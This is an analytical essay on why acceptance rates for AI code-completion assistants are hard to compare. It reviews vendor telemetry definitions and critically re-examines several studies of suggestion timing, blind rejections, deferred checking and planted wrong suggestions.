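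VS Code's interface has the most detailed categories. Besides the three outcomes for a suggestion, it has a separate set of reasons for discarding a whole list of suggestions, including "Empty", "TokenCancellation" and "LostRace". The first two correspond to the cases GitLab had to repair, and the third presumably means that another answer arrived first. An assistant's maker can use these reasons to keep unseen suggestions out of the acceptance rate, but isn't required to.

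Amazon's schema lists four suggestion states but doesn't define them. Presumably, EMPTY means that the model returned nothing and DISCARD means that the toolkit dropped the suggestion before showing it. If so, Amazon can separate unseen suggestions from the rest, but REJECT combines suggestions that users explicitly refused with those they ignored. Each record also includes the suggestion's type (line or block) and how long it took to arrive, so an analyst could check whether many rejected suggestions arrived late.

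Amazon does count ignored suggestions separately in another feature, inline chat, where the user types an instruction in the editor. AWS's *User activity report metrics* counts a suggestion as a "dismissal" if the user kept typing or did something else without explicitly accepting or rejecting it. GitHub's documentation instead distinguishes dismissing a suggestion from ignoring it by continuing to type. Adding the two companies' "dismissed" counts together would therefore mix explicit refusals with ignored suggestions.

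A metric's definition can also change while its name stays the same. Sourcegraph's handbook counts only completions in its acceptance rate, but the documentation for Sourcegraph's analytics service also counts auto-edits, which change existing code. Both use the same 750-millisecond threshold. If users accept auto-edits at a lower rate than completions, the combined rate will fall as auto-edits become more common, even if neither feature gets worse. Customers can avoid the problem by exporting the data, which lists the two kinds of suggestion separately.

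### Why companies' rates cannot be ranked

Murali and colleagues describe Meta's 22% as comparable to the rates at Google and GitHub, but GitHub's 27% for Copilot included suggestions regardless of how briefly they were displayed. Applying Sourcegraph's version of the 750-millisecond rule to Copilot could only raise its rate, because the rule removes unaccepted suggestions and keeps every acceptance. Under the same rule, the gap is therefore probably wider than five points. A wider gap wouldn't show that Copilot had the better model, because its users were volunteers working on varied projects, while CodeCompose's users were Meta employees working on the company's own code.

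Assistants with similar acceptance rates can also contribute very different shares of code. Meta found that 8% of the code its developers entered came from CodeCompose, while Google had reported 3% for its own assistant. Meta's paper calls the two acceptance rates comparable. An assistant can supply more code at the same acceptance rate if its suggestions are longer or more frequent.

JetBrains reports a 38% acceptance rate for Python, compared with 22% at Meta. A minimum display time is unlikely to explain this gap, because JetBrains doesn't state one and adding one would probably raise its figure further. The products also differ, as JetBrains removes low-scoring suggestions and those the editor's checks find to be invalid code before anyone sees them. Its figures also come from people who volunteered to test early versions of its editors. Semenkin and colleagues mention Copilot's rate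 of about 30% beside their own but warn against comparing tools by acceptance rate alone, which ignores the length of suggestions.

Devin's *The Golden Metrics* argues that Copilot raises its rate by showing fewer suggestions, and that Tabnine, another assistant, does so by keeping its suggestions short. It also says that Cody often took more than a second to respond, by which time the developer had usually moved on. These claims come from a competitor with an interest in pointing out how its rivals' rates mislead, but the point about slow answers is sound. In the invented log, a faster model lowered the rate while users accepted more suggestions.

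A shared counting rule would solve only part of the problem, as JetBrains' figures for different languages show. The company ran A/B tests comparing users who had only the ordinary completion menu with users who also had Full Line Code Completion, and measured how much of the code came from completion of any kind.

| Language | Acceptance rate | Share of code from completion, without the assistant | With the assistant |
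|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 38% | 23% | 29% |
| Python | 38% | 17% | 22% |
| Kotlin | 23% | 28% | 30% |
| C and C++ | 18% | 16% | 22% |

Go programmers accepted suggestions more than twice as often as C and C++ programmers, but the share of completed code rose by six percentage points in both groups. Two companies that use this assistant and count suggestions the same way could report acceptance rates of 38% and 18% just because one writes Go and the other writes C++.

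## A two-month trial of suggestion timing and blind rejections

In the first section's invented log, waiting longer to show suggestions raised the acceptance rate without any change to the model. A trial at ITMO University in Saint Petersburg suggests that this effect can be large in practice. Al Awad and colleagues varied how long their assistant waited after a keystroke before offering code, and acceptance rose from 4.9% with no delay to 18.6% with delays of about a second. Blind rejections, which the team defined as those made within 0.3 seconds of a suggestion appearing, almost disappeared over the same period.

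The 0.3-second rule caught far too few blind rejections in the trial for a drop in developers rejecting code they hadn't read to explain the rise in the acceptance rate.

### Three phases and their counts

The assistant was a VS Code plugin that used Alibaba's Qwen language models. Al Awad and colleagues offered it to 25 researchers and developers, and nine used it enough to contribute at least 50 suggestions each. These nine had at least three years of programming experience and worked mainly in Python. Most had used AI chatbots but not an assistant inside the editor.

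The trial had three phases, always in the same order and each at least two weeks long. In the first, the plugin issued a suggestion immediately after every keystroke. In the second, it waited a fixed time, which the team set between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds depending on the day. In the third, a small program called a controller adjusted the delay every minute based on how many suggestions the developer had been accepting.

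| Phase | Suggestions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Blind rejections | Share of rejections | Share of suggestions | Acceptance rate without blind rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5,460 | 267 | 4.9% | 453 | 8.7% | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Fixed delay | 1,225 | 189 | 15.4% | 13 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 15.6% |
| Adaptive delay | 1,032 | 192 | 18.6% | 3 | 0.36% | 0.29% | 18.7% |

The fall in blind rejections given in the paper's abstract, from 8.3% to 0.36%, compares a share of all suggestions with a share of rejections only. Measured consistently, blind rejections fell from 8.3% to 0.29% of all suggestions, or from 8.7% to 0.36% of rejections. The error makes the fall look slightly smaller than it was.

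The abstract also reports a 75% reduction in wasted calls to the model. Al Awad and colleagues divided suggestions by acceptances and got 20.4 calls per accepted suggestion in the first phase, 6.5 in the second and 5.4 in the third. These figures are the reciprocals of the three acceptance rates, so the reduction adds no separate evidence that the delays worked.

The first phase probably involved many more calls than 5,460. Nine people typing two characters a second would produce that many keystrokes in about five minutes, yet the phase lasted at least two weeks. Most requests therefore can't have been logged as suggestions, presumably because the next keystroke cancelled them. The paper doesn't explain which requests were logged. The 4.9% rate covers only the logged suggestions, and the true saving in calls may be larger than reported.

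The counts also don't show whether developers got more help from the assistant. Developers accepted 267 suggestions in the first phase and 189 and 192 in the later two. If the phases had been equally long, the delays would have raised the acceptance rate but cut the number of accepted suggestions by almost 30%. But the first phase may well have been longer, since the team says it produced more suggestions because it was the default. Nobody can work out acceptances per day without knowing the length of each phase or the hours people spent coding.

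### How the controller sets the delay

Each minute, the controller first uses a language model to classify the developer as either implementing (writing new code) or debugging, based on a short summary of the past minute's activity and code changes. The model's labels matched the team's own on about 84% of 100 one-minute intervals. The controller then allows delays of 0.8 to 1.4 seconds for implementing and 1.0 to 1.6 seconds for debugging.

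The team based these ranges on typing speed. For each minute of activity, they took the inverse of the average speed, so two characters a second became an interval of half a second. The 97th percentile of these intervals was 1.07 seconds for implementing and 1.29 seconds for debugging. They rounded these to base delays of 1.1 and 1.3 seconds and allowed 0.3 seconds on either side. A one-minute average is a rough guide to individual pauses because fast typing followed by a long pause can give the same average as slow, steady typing.

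Within the range, the delay depends on *A*, the developer's acceptance rate over the last minute. The controller converts it to a delay in five steps:

- *A* = accepted ÷ (accepted + rejected), or 0 if there were neither
- raw score = *L*(10 × (*A* − 0.15)), where *L*(*x*) = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)) − 1
- *S* = 2 × (raw score − *L*(−1.5)) ÷ (*L*(8.5) − *L*(−1.5)) − 1
- target delay = base delay × (1 − *K* × *S*), where *K* = (longest − shortest) ÷ (longest + shortest)
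- new delay = old delay + (target − old delay), with the change limited to 0.1 seconds either way

*L* is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and is steepest when *A* is 15%. The third step stretches the result so that *S* is exactly −1 when the developer accepts nothing and 1 when she accepts everything. *K* times the base delay is always 0.3 seconds here, so the fourth step subtracts 0.3 × *S* seconds from the base delay.

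Suppose a developer is implementing and accepted one of the five suggestions shown in the last minute. *A* is 0.2, so the raw score is *L*(0.5), or 0.245. *L*(−1.5) is −0.635 and *L*(8.5) is almost 1, which makes *S* about 0.077. The target is 1.1 − 0.3 × 0.077, or 1.08 seconds. If the old delay was 1.3 seconds, the controller can reduce it only to 1.2 seconds in this update.

| Acceptance in the last minute | Target delay when implementing |
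|---|---|
| 0% | 1.40 s |
| 10% | 1.26 s |
| 20% | 1.08 s |
| 30% | 0.93 s |
| 50% | 0.82 s |
| 100% | 0.80 s |

The controller treats a minute without suggestions as if the developer had rejected every suggestion. If she spends that minute reading documentation, the controller sets the longest target delay, 1.4 seconds, although it has no evidence about whether she wants suggestions. Keeping the previous delay would have been more neutral.

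Minutes with only a few suggestions cause a similar problem. If each decision is independent, a developer who accepts 18.6% of suggestions and sees three in a minute will accept none of them about 54% of the time. Each time, her delay would move towards the maximum even though her underlying acceptance rate hadn't changed. The third phase may therefore have had longer delays on average than the second, which matters when comparing the two.

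### Late suggestions logged as rejections

An earlier version of the controller didn't limit how much the delay could change in one update. The delay could jump by several hundred milliseconds from one minute to the next, so some suggestions arrived after the developer had started typing again, and the plugin logged them as rejections. Al Awad and colleagues noticed that this inflated the rejection count. They report that the 0.1-second limit eliminated the problem, but they don't say how many entries it had affected.

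This can happen when a pause is only slightly longer than the delay. For example, a developer might pause for 1.2 seconds when the model takes 0.2 seconds to answer. With a delay of 0.9 seconds, the suggestion arrives 0.1 seconds before she resumes, but with a delay of 1.1 seconds, it arrives 0.1 seconds after. Chromium's check for a moved cursor guards against this.

False rejections do more harm here than on a dashboard because the controller acts on them. In the example above, the developer accepted one suggestion and rejected four. If two of those four arrived too late for her to consider, she accepted one of the three she could have considered, and the target should have been 0.90 seconds instead of 1.08. The controller would then make her wait longer because it had mistimed earlier suggestions.

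The trial's rule for logging a rejection could also have affected the count of blind rejections, but the timing paper doesn't state it. A companion paper, *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025), gives the rule for a similar plugin, used by participants who fit the same description. It logged a rejection when the developer requested another suggestion without accepting the last one, or after 30 seconds of inactivity.

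If the timing trial used the same rule, delays would have removed most blind rejections from the log whether or not developers read more of the suggestions. With no delay, the next keystroke immediately requests a new suggestion, which rejects the old one. With a 0.6-second delay, the request goes out at least 0.6 seconds after that keystroke. By then the old suggestion has been displayed too long to count as a blind rejection, even if the developer typed straight over it. The later phases still had 16 blind rejections, so the plugin could log some rejections faster, perhaps when a developer pressed Escape. That doesn't establish when it logged a rejection if the developer just kept typing.

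### How little the blind rejections explain

Blind rejections explain almost none of the rise in acceptance, even if all of them were logged correctly. Removing all 453 from the first phase leaves 267 acceptances out of 5,007 suggestions, or 5.3%. Removing the 13 from the second phase gives an acceptance rate of 15.6%. The gap between the two phases shrinks from 10.5 percentage points to 10.3.

For the first phase's acceptance rate to reach 15.6%, about 3,750 of its 5,193 rejections (72%) would have to be uninformative, more than eight times as many as the 0.3-second rule caught. Excluding them would leave about 1,710 suggestions, with 267 accepted and about 1,445 rejected. Matching the third phase's rate would require about 4,030 uninformative rejections.

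This shows only that the measured blind rejections can't account for the change, not that developers read the remaining suggestions. Al Awad and colleagues say the jump in acceptance "confirms" that poorly timed suggestions are a major source of noise. They may be right, but the evidence would have to come from rejections that their rule didn't classify as blind.

The rule could count a great many rejections as considered even though the developer never stopped typing. Someone typing steadily at two characters a second leaves half a second between keystrokes. A suggestion that appears 0.1 seconds after one keystroke and vanishes at the next is on screen for 0.4 seconds, long enough for the rule to treat it as a considered rejection. A rejection counts as blind only if the gap is shorter than 0.3 seconds or the suggestion arrives late in a longer gap. Meta's 750-millisecond rule would exclude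 many more of these brief displays.

### Other reasons acceptance may have risen

A suggestion that appears after a pause may be better because the model has more text to work from. While a developer is typing a variable name, the model has to predict the rest of the name as well as the rest of the line. A second later she may have finished the name and typed an equals sign, which leaves much less to predict. A higher acceptance rate after a delay can therefore reflect better code, even though the model is the same.

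The delay also changes which moments get a suggestion. Fast typists who know what they want to write will often resume before a 1.1-second wait is over, while someone who is stuck will still be paused. In their companion paper, Al Awad and colleagues found that users were often more likely to accept a suggestion when their typing was slow or broken. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* distinguishes rejections of poor suggestions from rejections because the user doesn't want a suggestion at that moment, and notes that the two reasons probably overlap a good deal. In this trial, a delay could have reduced both kinds of rejection.

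A team could separate these effects by requesting the suggestion immediately but varying when it appears. If acceptance still rose with the delay, better context couldn't be the reason, because the model would have seen the same code at every delay. The team could also generate a second suggestion at the end of the pause, without showing it, and check which was closer to what the developer went on to write.

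Changes over time are harder to rule out, because every developer had the phases in the same order and any such change would look like an effect of the delay. Most developers were new to this kind of tool, and before the second month they had weeks to learn when its suggestions were worth taking. Their work may also have changed, for instance from starting a project to extending it. People who disliked the assistant may have used it less as the trial went on, so that more of the later suggestions went to those who liked it.

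Al Awad and colleagues argue that two months was long enough for the novelty to wear off. That would rule out novelty as an explanation only if it wore off before the first comparison, and it would not rule out changes in tasks or in who was using the plugin. The timing trial also calls for the caution they express in the companion paper, where they acknowledge that comparing two periods without random assignment limits causal claims and name experience, type of task and familiarity with the plugin as possible influences.

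The second phase could have provided better evidence, since its fixed delay changed from day to day. Higher acceptance on days with a 1.4-second delay than on days with a 0.6-second delay would support the team's explanation, especially if the delays came in random order. But the paper reports only the total for the phase.

The adaptive delays also ranged higher than the fixed ones, from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds compared with 0.6 to 1.4. The extra 3.2 percentage points might therefore come entirely from waiting longer rather than from adjusting the delay to each developer. A fair test would compare the controller with a fixed delay equal to its average.

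### Why the suggestions are not independent

Al Awad and colleagues compared the acceptance rates with a two-proportion z-test, which measures the difference between two percentages relative to the variation expected by chance. The change from no delay to fixed delays gave a z of 13.2 and a p-value below 10⁻³⁸. The change from fixed to adaptive delays gave a z of 2.0 and a p-value of 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Both tests treat each suggestion as independent evidence, as if each of the 7,717 responses came from a different person.

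But most or all of the suggestions came from nine people, and people differ in how readily they accept code. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students solve the same programming problem with Copilot, and the students' acceptance rates ranged from 10% to 53%. Decisions within a session also affect one another. Al Awad and colleagues found in their companion paper that a developer's recent acceptance rate was the best predictor of whether she would accept the next suggestion.

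Statisticians often allow for this with the design effect, which estimates how much clustering increases the variance of a result:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of suggestions per person, and *ρ* is the within-user correlation, which is 0 if two decisions by the same person are no more alike than decisions by different people, and 1 if each person always makes the same decision. Dividing the number of suggestions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent suggestions that would be equally informative.

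The trial doesn't report the correlation, so the table uses 0.05 as an illustration. This value is plausible because the spread among Prather and colleagues' students corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.06, and part of that spread is chance. The table also assumes that each of the nine developers saw the same number of suggestions.

| Phase | Suggestions per person | Design effect | Effective sample size | Published 95% interval | Adjusted 95% interval |
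|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 607 | 31.3 | 175 | 4.3–5.5% | 1.7–8.1% |
| Fixed delay | 136 | 7.8 | 158 | 13.4–17.5% | 9.8–21.1% |
| Adaptive delay | 115 | 6.7 | 154 | 16.2–21.0% | 12.5–24.7% |

The first phase had more than four times as many suggestions as the second but was only slightly more informative. With nine people and a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size cannot exceed 180, however long the trial runs. Recruiting more people would help far more than collecting more suggestions from the same ones.

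After this adjustment, the z for the change from no delay to fixed delays falls from 13.2 to about 3.2. Chance would still be an unlikely explanation for the difference, which would fail the usual significance test only if the correlation reached about 0.14. For the change from fixed to adaptive delays, the z falls to about 0.7, so chance could easily explain the difference. That result barely passed the test before the adjustment, and a correlation of 0.0005 would be enough to make it fail.

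The paper illustrates the adaptive controller with a session in which one developer accepted 74 of 266 suggestions. If this session belongs to the third phase, as its adaptive delays imply, it supplied 39% of that phase's acceptances. The acceptance rate for the rest of the phase would then be 118 of 766 suggestions, or 15.4%, the same as with fixed delays, so the adaptive controller's entire advantage may come from this one session.

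The design effect is only a rough correction here because it treats the three phases as if they involved different developers, when the same nine took part in all of them. If one developer always accepts twice as many suggestions as her colleagues, comparing her with herself across phases removes that difference and makes the comparison more precise than the table implies. But if two of the nine supplied most of the suggestions, the effective sample would be smaller than the correction suggests.

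Uneven use can also change the combined acceptance rate when no developer's own rate has changed. Suppose one developer always accepts 5% of suggestions and another always accepts 30%. If the first receives 90% of the suggestions in one phase and half in the next, their combined rate rises from 7.5% to 17.5%. Calculating each developer's rate in each phase and examining the nine differences would avoid this problem, but readers can't do this from the published tables because the paper doesn't give counts per person.

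*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* describes a sounder approach. JetBrains ran A/B tests and judged the results by repeatedly resampling users, each with all their suggestions, instead of individual suggestions. In one comparison with 157 Kotlin programmers, the share of suggestions that users actively cancelled fell by 35%, and even that drop wasn't statistically significant, so a trial with nine people is unlikely to detect an improvement of 3.2 percentage points.

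### How much anyone can read in 0.3 seconds

Al Awad and colleagues chose the 0.3-second threshold because pilot studies showed that faster rejections "consistently reflected blind dismissals". They don't describe those studies or say how they knew a developer hadn't read a suggestion. Eye-tracking research offers an independent check.

When people read, their eyes pause on one spot before jumping to the next, and each pause is called a fixation. In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) recorded the eye movements of students writing a Minesweeper game in VS Code and analysed data from 15 of the students. With Copilot, their first fixation on a token (a name, symbol or other small unit of code) averaged 273 milliseconds. They spent 585 milliseconds on each token in total, usually in about two fixations.

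A developer therefore has time for roughly one fixation in 0.3 seconds, and she also needs time to notice the suggestion and press a key. She is very unlikely to have read the whole suggestion before rejecting it that fast, unless it is only a token or two long. So 0.3 seconds looks like a safe cutoff for identifying rejections made too soon for reading, although she might still have recognised a familiar line from its first word or seen at a glance that a ten-line block wasn't what she wanted.

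The 0.3-second cutoff is much less useful for finding all the suggestions that nobody read. Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Structure*, use ordinary English reading speeds to estimate that people need about 200 to 340 milliseconds per token. At that pace, an eight-token suggestion takes 1.6 to 2.7 seconds to read. Programmers skip around in code and don't read every bracket, so they may need less. Still, over a wide range of times above 0.3 seconds, a developer could have read all, part or none of a suggestion.

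A long dwell time doesn't show that a user evaluated a suggestion carefully, either. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026), students' dwell time averaged 12.2 seconds, long enough to read a single line. Yet students with longer dwell times were only slightly less likely to accept deliberately wrong suggestions (a correlation of −0.26).

### How to validate a threshold

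A team that wants to separate blind from considered rejections should start by plotting the dwell times of all its rejections. If many developers type straight through suggestions, the plot may have one peak at their usual gap between keystrokes and a second, broader peak where people stopped to read. The dip between them would be a reasonable place for a threshold. If the plot has only one peak, any threshold will misclassify many rejections of both kinds. The team should plot short and long suggestions separately, and do the same for fast and slow typists, because a half-second may be long enough to read a short suggestion but not a long one, and may be a pause for a fast typist but a normal gap between keystrokes for a slow one.

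A control group would make the plot easier to interpret. The assistant could withhold a random share of suggestions and still log the time until the next keystroke. If that time is the same whether or not a suggestion is shown, the suggestion probably had no effect on the developer. A longer time when a suggestion is shown would be a sign that developers were looking at it.

The next step is to recalculate all three acceptance rates with thresholds of, say, 0.2, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 2 seconds and see whether the conclusion changes. If the gap between the first two phases nearly closed at 0.75 seconds, unread suggestions would be a strong explanation for the rise. If the gap remained at 2 seconds, better context or changes over time would look more likely. Al Awad and colleagues logged a decision time for every suggestion and have published an anonymised dataset, so this test may already be possible.

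Results can also vary too much to support any threshold. *A Term-Based Methodology for Query Reformulation Understanding* (2016) tested whether the time people spent on a web page could show that they had read it, by checking whether words from the page appeared in their next search. The match improved slightly as the minimum time increased, but the results were so inconsistent that the study dropped the measure.

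Finally, the threshold needs checking against something other than time. Programmers can label recordings of their own sessions, or an eye tracker can show whether they looked at each suggestion. In an invented example, programmers reject 200 suggestions, 128 of which they never looked at. The 0.3-second rule flags 40 of the rejections as blind, 38 of them correctly. The rule is therefore right for 95% of the rejections it flags, but it misses 90 of the 128 unseen suggestions. If a study reported both numbers, readers could tell whether a drop in blind rejections means that fewer suggestions go unread.

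Such a study is feasible. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, used a plugin called CodeGRITS to record gaze and editor events together for 28 programmers. Their eye tracker took 60 readings a second, which gives 18 readings in 0.3 seconds. Prather and colleagues replayed their students' eye movements over screen recordings and could see that one student at least glanced at the suggestions before ignoring them, while another carried on without looking at a long one.

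Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as looking at a suggestion. Su and colleagues count a gaze as a fixation once it lasts 100 milliseconds, whereas Tang and colleagues describe fixations as lasting more than 200 milliseconds. A suggestion glanced at for 150 milliseconds would count as seen under the first definition but not the second.

Laboratory eye trackers limit such checks to a few dozen people. In *GAZEAIDE*, Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues (2026) present an open-source tool that estimates gaze with a webcam and links it to lines of code in a JetBrains editor, which could make larger studies practical. They haven't yet evaluated its accuracy for single lines during natural reading, and they caution that it estimates what was in view, not what the developer understood. Line-level accuracy wouldn't be enough to tell whether a developer looked at the suggestion or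 at her own code, because grey text usually begins on the line she is already typing. A study needs to locate her gaze within the line, as Al Madi did with a purpose-built tool that mapped each fixation to a single token.

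## Labelled sessions and planted errors: what programmers do before they accept or reject

An eye tracker can show that a programmer looked at a suggestion, but not whether she was checking it or waiting for it to go away. Two studies used other methods to find out what programmers were doing. In one, programmers watched recordings of their own work and labelled their activities. In the other, researchers deliberately added wrong suggestions to the real ones and counted how many students accepted them. Both studies cast doubt on acceptances as well as rejections.

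### Programmers label their own recordings

For *Reading between the lines*, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers from their own organisation to each solve a task with the August 2022 version of Copilot. The tasks took 12 minutes on average. Straight afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session, which the labelling tool had split into segments at every logged event, and chose one of 12 labels for each segment. Participants could write their own labels but did so only three times, so the list seems to have covered what they did.

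| Activity | Share of session time | Share of suggestions accepted when shown during it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about or verifying a suggestion | 22.4% | 80% |
| Writing new functionality | 14.1% | 7% |
| Editing the last suggestion | 11.9% | 3% |
| Crafting a prompt | 11.6% | 11% |
| Debugging or testing | 11.3% | 23% |
| Thinking about new code to write | 10.9% | 12% |
| Looking up documentation | 7.5% | 0% |
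| Editing their own code | 4.3% | 7% |
| Waiting for a suggestion | 4.2% | 10% |
| Deferring thought for later | 1.4% | 98% |
| Writing documentation | 0.5% | 40% |
| Not thinking | 0.01% | – |

Programmers spent more time checking suggestions than doing anything else. In the average session, they spent 51.5% of their time checking suggestions, waiting for them, putting off thinking about them, editing them and writing prompts to get them.

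The right-hand column helps explain the rejections. Participants accepted 34% of the 1,024 suggestions Copilot showed, but 80% of the ones they were checking and only 7% of the ones that appeared while they were writing something new. Another 234 suggestions appeared while they were writing a prompt, often a comment describing the code they wanted, and they accepted 10.7% of these. So about 209 rejections, or three in ten of the study's total, came before the programmer had finished saying what she wanted.

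The 80% is probably too high as an estimate of how often people accept what they have read. Mozannar and colleagues told participants to choose a typing label for any segment that included typing, even if they had checked the suggestion first. A programmer who read a suggestion, disliked it and typed her own line could therefore end up under "writing new functionality". People may also remember checking a suggestion more readily if they went on to accept it. (The paper's main text gives 70% instead of 80%. According to the appendix of the preprint, that figure counts acceptances within the next two logged events.)

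### Accepting first and checking later

Participants used the label "deferring thought for later" 61 times, to mean that they took a suggestion without fully checking it but planned to check it afterwards. They accepted 98% of the suggestions shown in this state. If each label belongs to a different suggestion, deferrals account for about 60 of the study's 348 acceptances, or one in six.

Suggestions that programmers accepted before checking averaged 76 characters and those they checked first averaged 69, a difference well within chance, so length doesn't explain the habit. Some programmers accepted first to see the code in the editor's usual colours, because suggestions appear in grey. Others wanted to see what Copilot would suggest next. In one example, Copilot wrote a class for a statistical model one line at a time, and an early line called a method named "cost" that didn't exist yet.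 The programmer couldn't judge that line until she had accepted several more. The log then records multiple acceptances for one decision, much like the halved suggestions that Ziegler and colleagues warned about.

Time to accept is a poor measure of checking when programmers defer checking a suggestion. They accepted deferred suggestions after 3.25 seconds on average. In 53% of cases they checked the code immediately after accepting it, which took another 22.5 seconds on average. Including this time raises the mean for all deferred suggestions to 15.2 seconds, so time to accept leaves out almost four-fifths of the checking. Even when programmers checked suggestions before pressing Tab, they went back to 19% of them immediately after accepting, which raised the mean from 4.0 to 7.0 seconds.

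A fall in time to accept is therefore hard to interpret. If a new version of an assistant suggested code that was harder to read in grey, people might press Tab sooner to see it properly. Time to accept would fall and the acceptance rate would rise, but only because users were checking the code after accepting it instead of before.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that deferral inflates acceptance rates, and they recommend counting the accepted suggestions that survive for, say, ten minutes. Their data partly support this, because participants edited 53% of the suggestions they had deferred and only 18% of those they had checked first. But a suggestion that the programmer never checks stays in the file, so this measure counts it as a success.

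The sample is small, and 11 of the 21 participants had never used Copilot. Still, other researchers have found the labels useful. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) adapts them to coding agents, adding states such as following the agent's actions. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) cites the 22.4% and suggests that checking may be more of a burden with agents, though the study behind that suggestion couldn't measure checking time precisely.

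### Clover's planted errors

Self-labelling depends on people knowing and admitting what they did. Hutchison and colleagues instead used Clover, a VS Code extension that offers single-line suggestions from Google's Gemini 3 model and sometimes plants a wrong one as an attention check. For example, a student who needs "count++" to add one to a counter fails the check if she accepts "count--", which subtracts one.

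The participants were students in a second programming course at Temple University, and the analysis covers 55 of them. They had an hour to write a Java solution to the rainfall problem, a common exercise in computing education research. Nobody told them about the planted errors, and the university's ethics board approved the deception. They earned credit for taking part regardless of their results, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose code other people will use.

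Clover sorts responses more finely than most commercial logs.

| Event | What the student did | Clover counts it as | Mean per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tab accept | Pressed Tab and left the code alone at first | Accepted | 17.1 |
| Slow accept | Typed the suggestion out by hand | Accepted | 1.3 |
| Accept then modify | Pressed Tab and edited the code at once | Rejected | 17.7 |
| Accept then delete | Pressed Tab and deleted the code at once | Rejected | 0.6 |
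| Ignore | Typed something else, ran the code or clicked away | Rejected | 36.3 |

By Clover's rule, the students accepted 18.4 of 73 suggestions, or 25%. But they pressed Tab on 35.4 of them, so a log that counts every Tab press as an acceptance would give 48%. The difference comes almost entirely from suggestions that students took and immediately edited. It's odd to call all of these rejections, since a student who takes a line and renames one variable has found it useful.

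Clover also treats edits inconsistently. Students typed out 71 suggestions by hand and changed 53 of them straight afterwards. Clover counts those 53 as accepted, but it would have counted them as rejected if the students had pressed Tab and then made the same changes.

Under these rules, a student who presses Tab on a planted error passes the check if she notices the error and fixes it at once. If she takes one more line before going back, as the programmers in Mozannar's study sometimes did, she fails even though she caught the mistake. A student who never looks at any suggestion passes every check. Passing therefore shows that a student didn't keep the wrong code, but not that she was paying attention.

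### What a correlation of 0.73 can show

Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab tended to fail more checks. The Spearman correlation, which compares the students' rank order on the two measures, was 0.73, by far the strongest link with failed checks in the study. Hutchison and colleagues treat frequent Tab acceptance as a possible sign of reduced engagement.

Part of this correlation is built in, because someone who accepts every suggestion must accept the planted errors too, and someone who accepts nothing accepts none of them. Clover also includes the planted errors in the total used to calculate the Tab acceptance rate.

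A correlation like 0.73 could come from a class in which the students who accepted suggestions most often were no less attentive than the others. For a rough calculation with invented inputs, suppose that no student reads the suggestions and each accepts them at random, at their own rate. Let those rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 20 points. If each student saw 73 suggestions and four planted errors, the expected correlation between acceptance rate and failure rate would be about 0.74. With ten planted errors it would be about 0.86, because the failure rate would be less noisy. Both calculated figures are ordinary correlations.

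The result is still good evidence that wrong code got through, and that it got through more often for students who accepted suggestions more often. If all the students had read each suggestion and rejected the wrong ones, hardly anyone would have failed a check, and there would have been little for acceptance to correlate with. But the result isn't evidence that the students who accepted more were worse at telling good code from bad. Testing that requires comparing each student's acceptance of real suggestions with her acceptance of planted ones, as in this invented example.

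| Student | Real suggestions accepted | Planted errors accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Refuses nearly everything | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Reads and judges | 80% | 10% | 70 points |

The failure rate alone puts the student who refuses nearly everything level with the one who reads. The gap separates them.

Researchers who study reliance on AI advice have made the same distinction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that measure both. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates how likely a person is to follow a recommendation from how well she can tell situations apart. Clover records responses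 to both real and planted suggestions, so Hutchison and colleagues could calculate the gap for each student. The figure would be approximate, because some of Gemini's real suggestions will also have been wrong or unwanted.

### Dwell time and test scores

The evidence that dwell time indicates careful reading is even weaker. Its correlation with failed checks (−0.26) falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with 55 people. Students who took longer to respond also pressed Tab less (−0.47), which could fully explain the correlation, since people who accept fewer suggestions fail fewer checks.

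The published coefficients are enough to test this with a partial correlation, which estimates how dwell time and failed checks would be related among students with the same Tab acceptance rate:

(−0.26 − 0.73 × (−0.47)) ÷ √((1 − 0.73²) × (1 − 0.47²)) = 0.14

Among students who accepted equally often, those with longer dwell times failed slightly more checks, so the sign has changed, though 0.14 is too small to distinguish from zero here. I would not draw any conclusion from the reversal, but the original −0.26 is no reason to think that slower students were reading more closely.

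The dwell times also can't all have been spent reading. They averaged 12.2 seconds for a single line, and individual students' averages ranged from 1.7 to 39.1 seconds. In *Developer Reading Behavior While Summarizing Java Methods* (2019), an expert working out what a method did spent a total of 3.8 seconds on one line, including return visits. The programmers in Mozannar's study took an average of 6.1 seconds to respond to Copilot, which could suggest several lines at once. A few long breaks can make up most of Clover's average. If a student spent 3 seconds on each of 70 suggestions and left three others on screen for nearly four minutes each, her mean would be about 12 seconds.

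Short dwell times don't rule out checking, either. Students who responded faster tended to run their programs more often (a correlation of −0.47 between dwell time and number of runs). Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some of them accepted code quickly and then ran the program to check it.

The paper contradicts itself on whether longer dwell times go with better results. The correlation between dwell time and the number of tests a student's program passed was −0.17, so slower students did slightly worse. The results section reports this, but the discussion links longer dwell times to "slightly improved task performance" and concludes that looking more carefully tends to help. The correlation is too weak to support either claim, because with 55 students it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.42 to 0.10.

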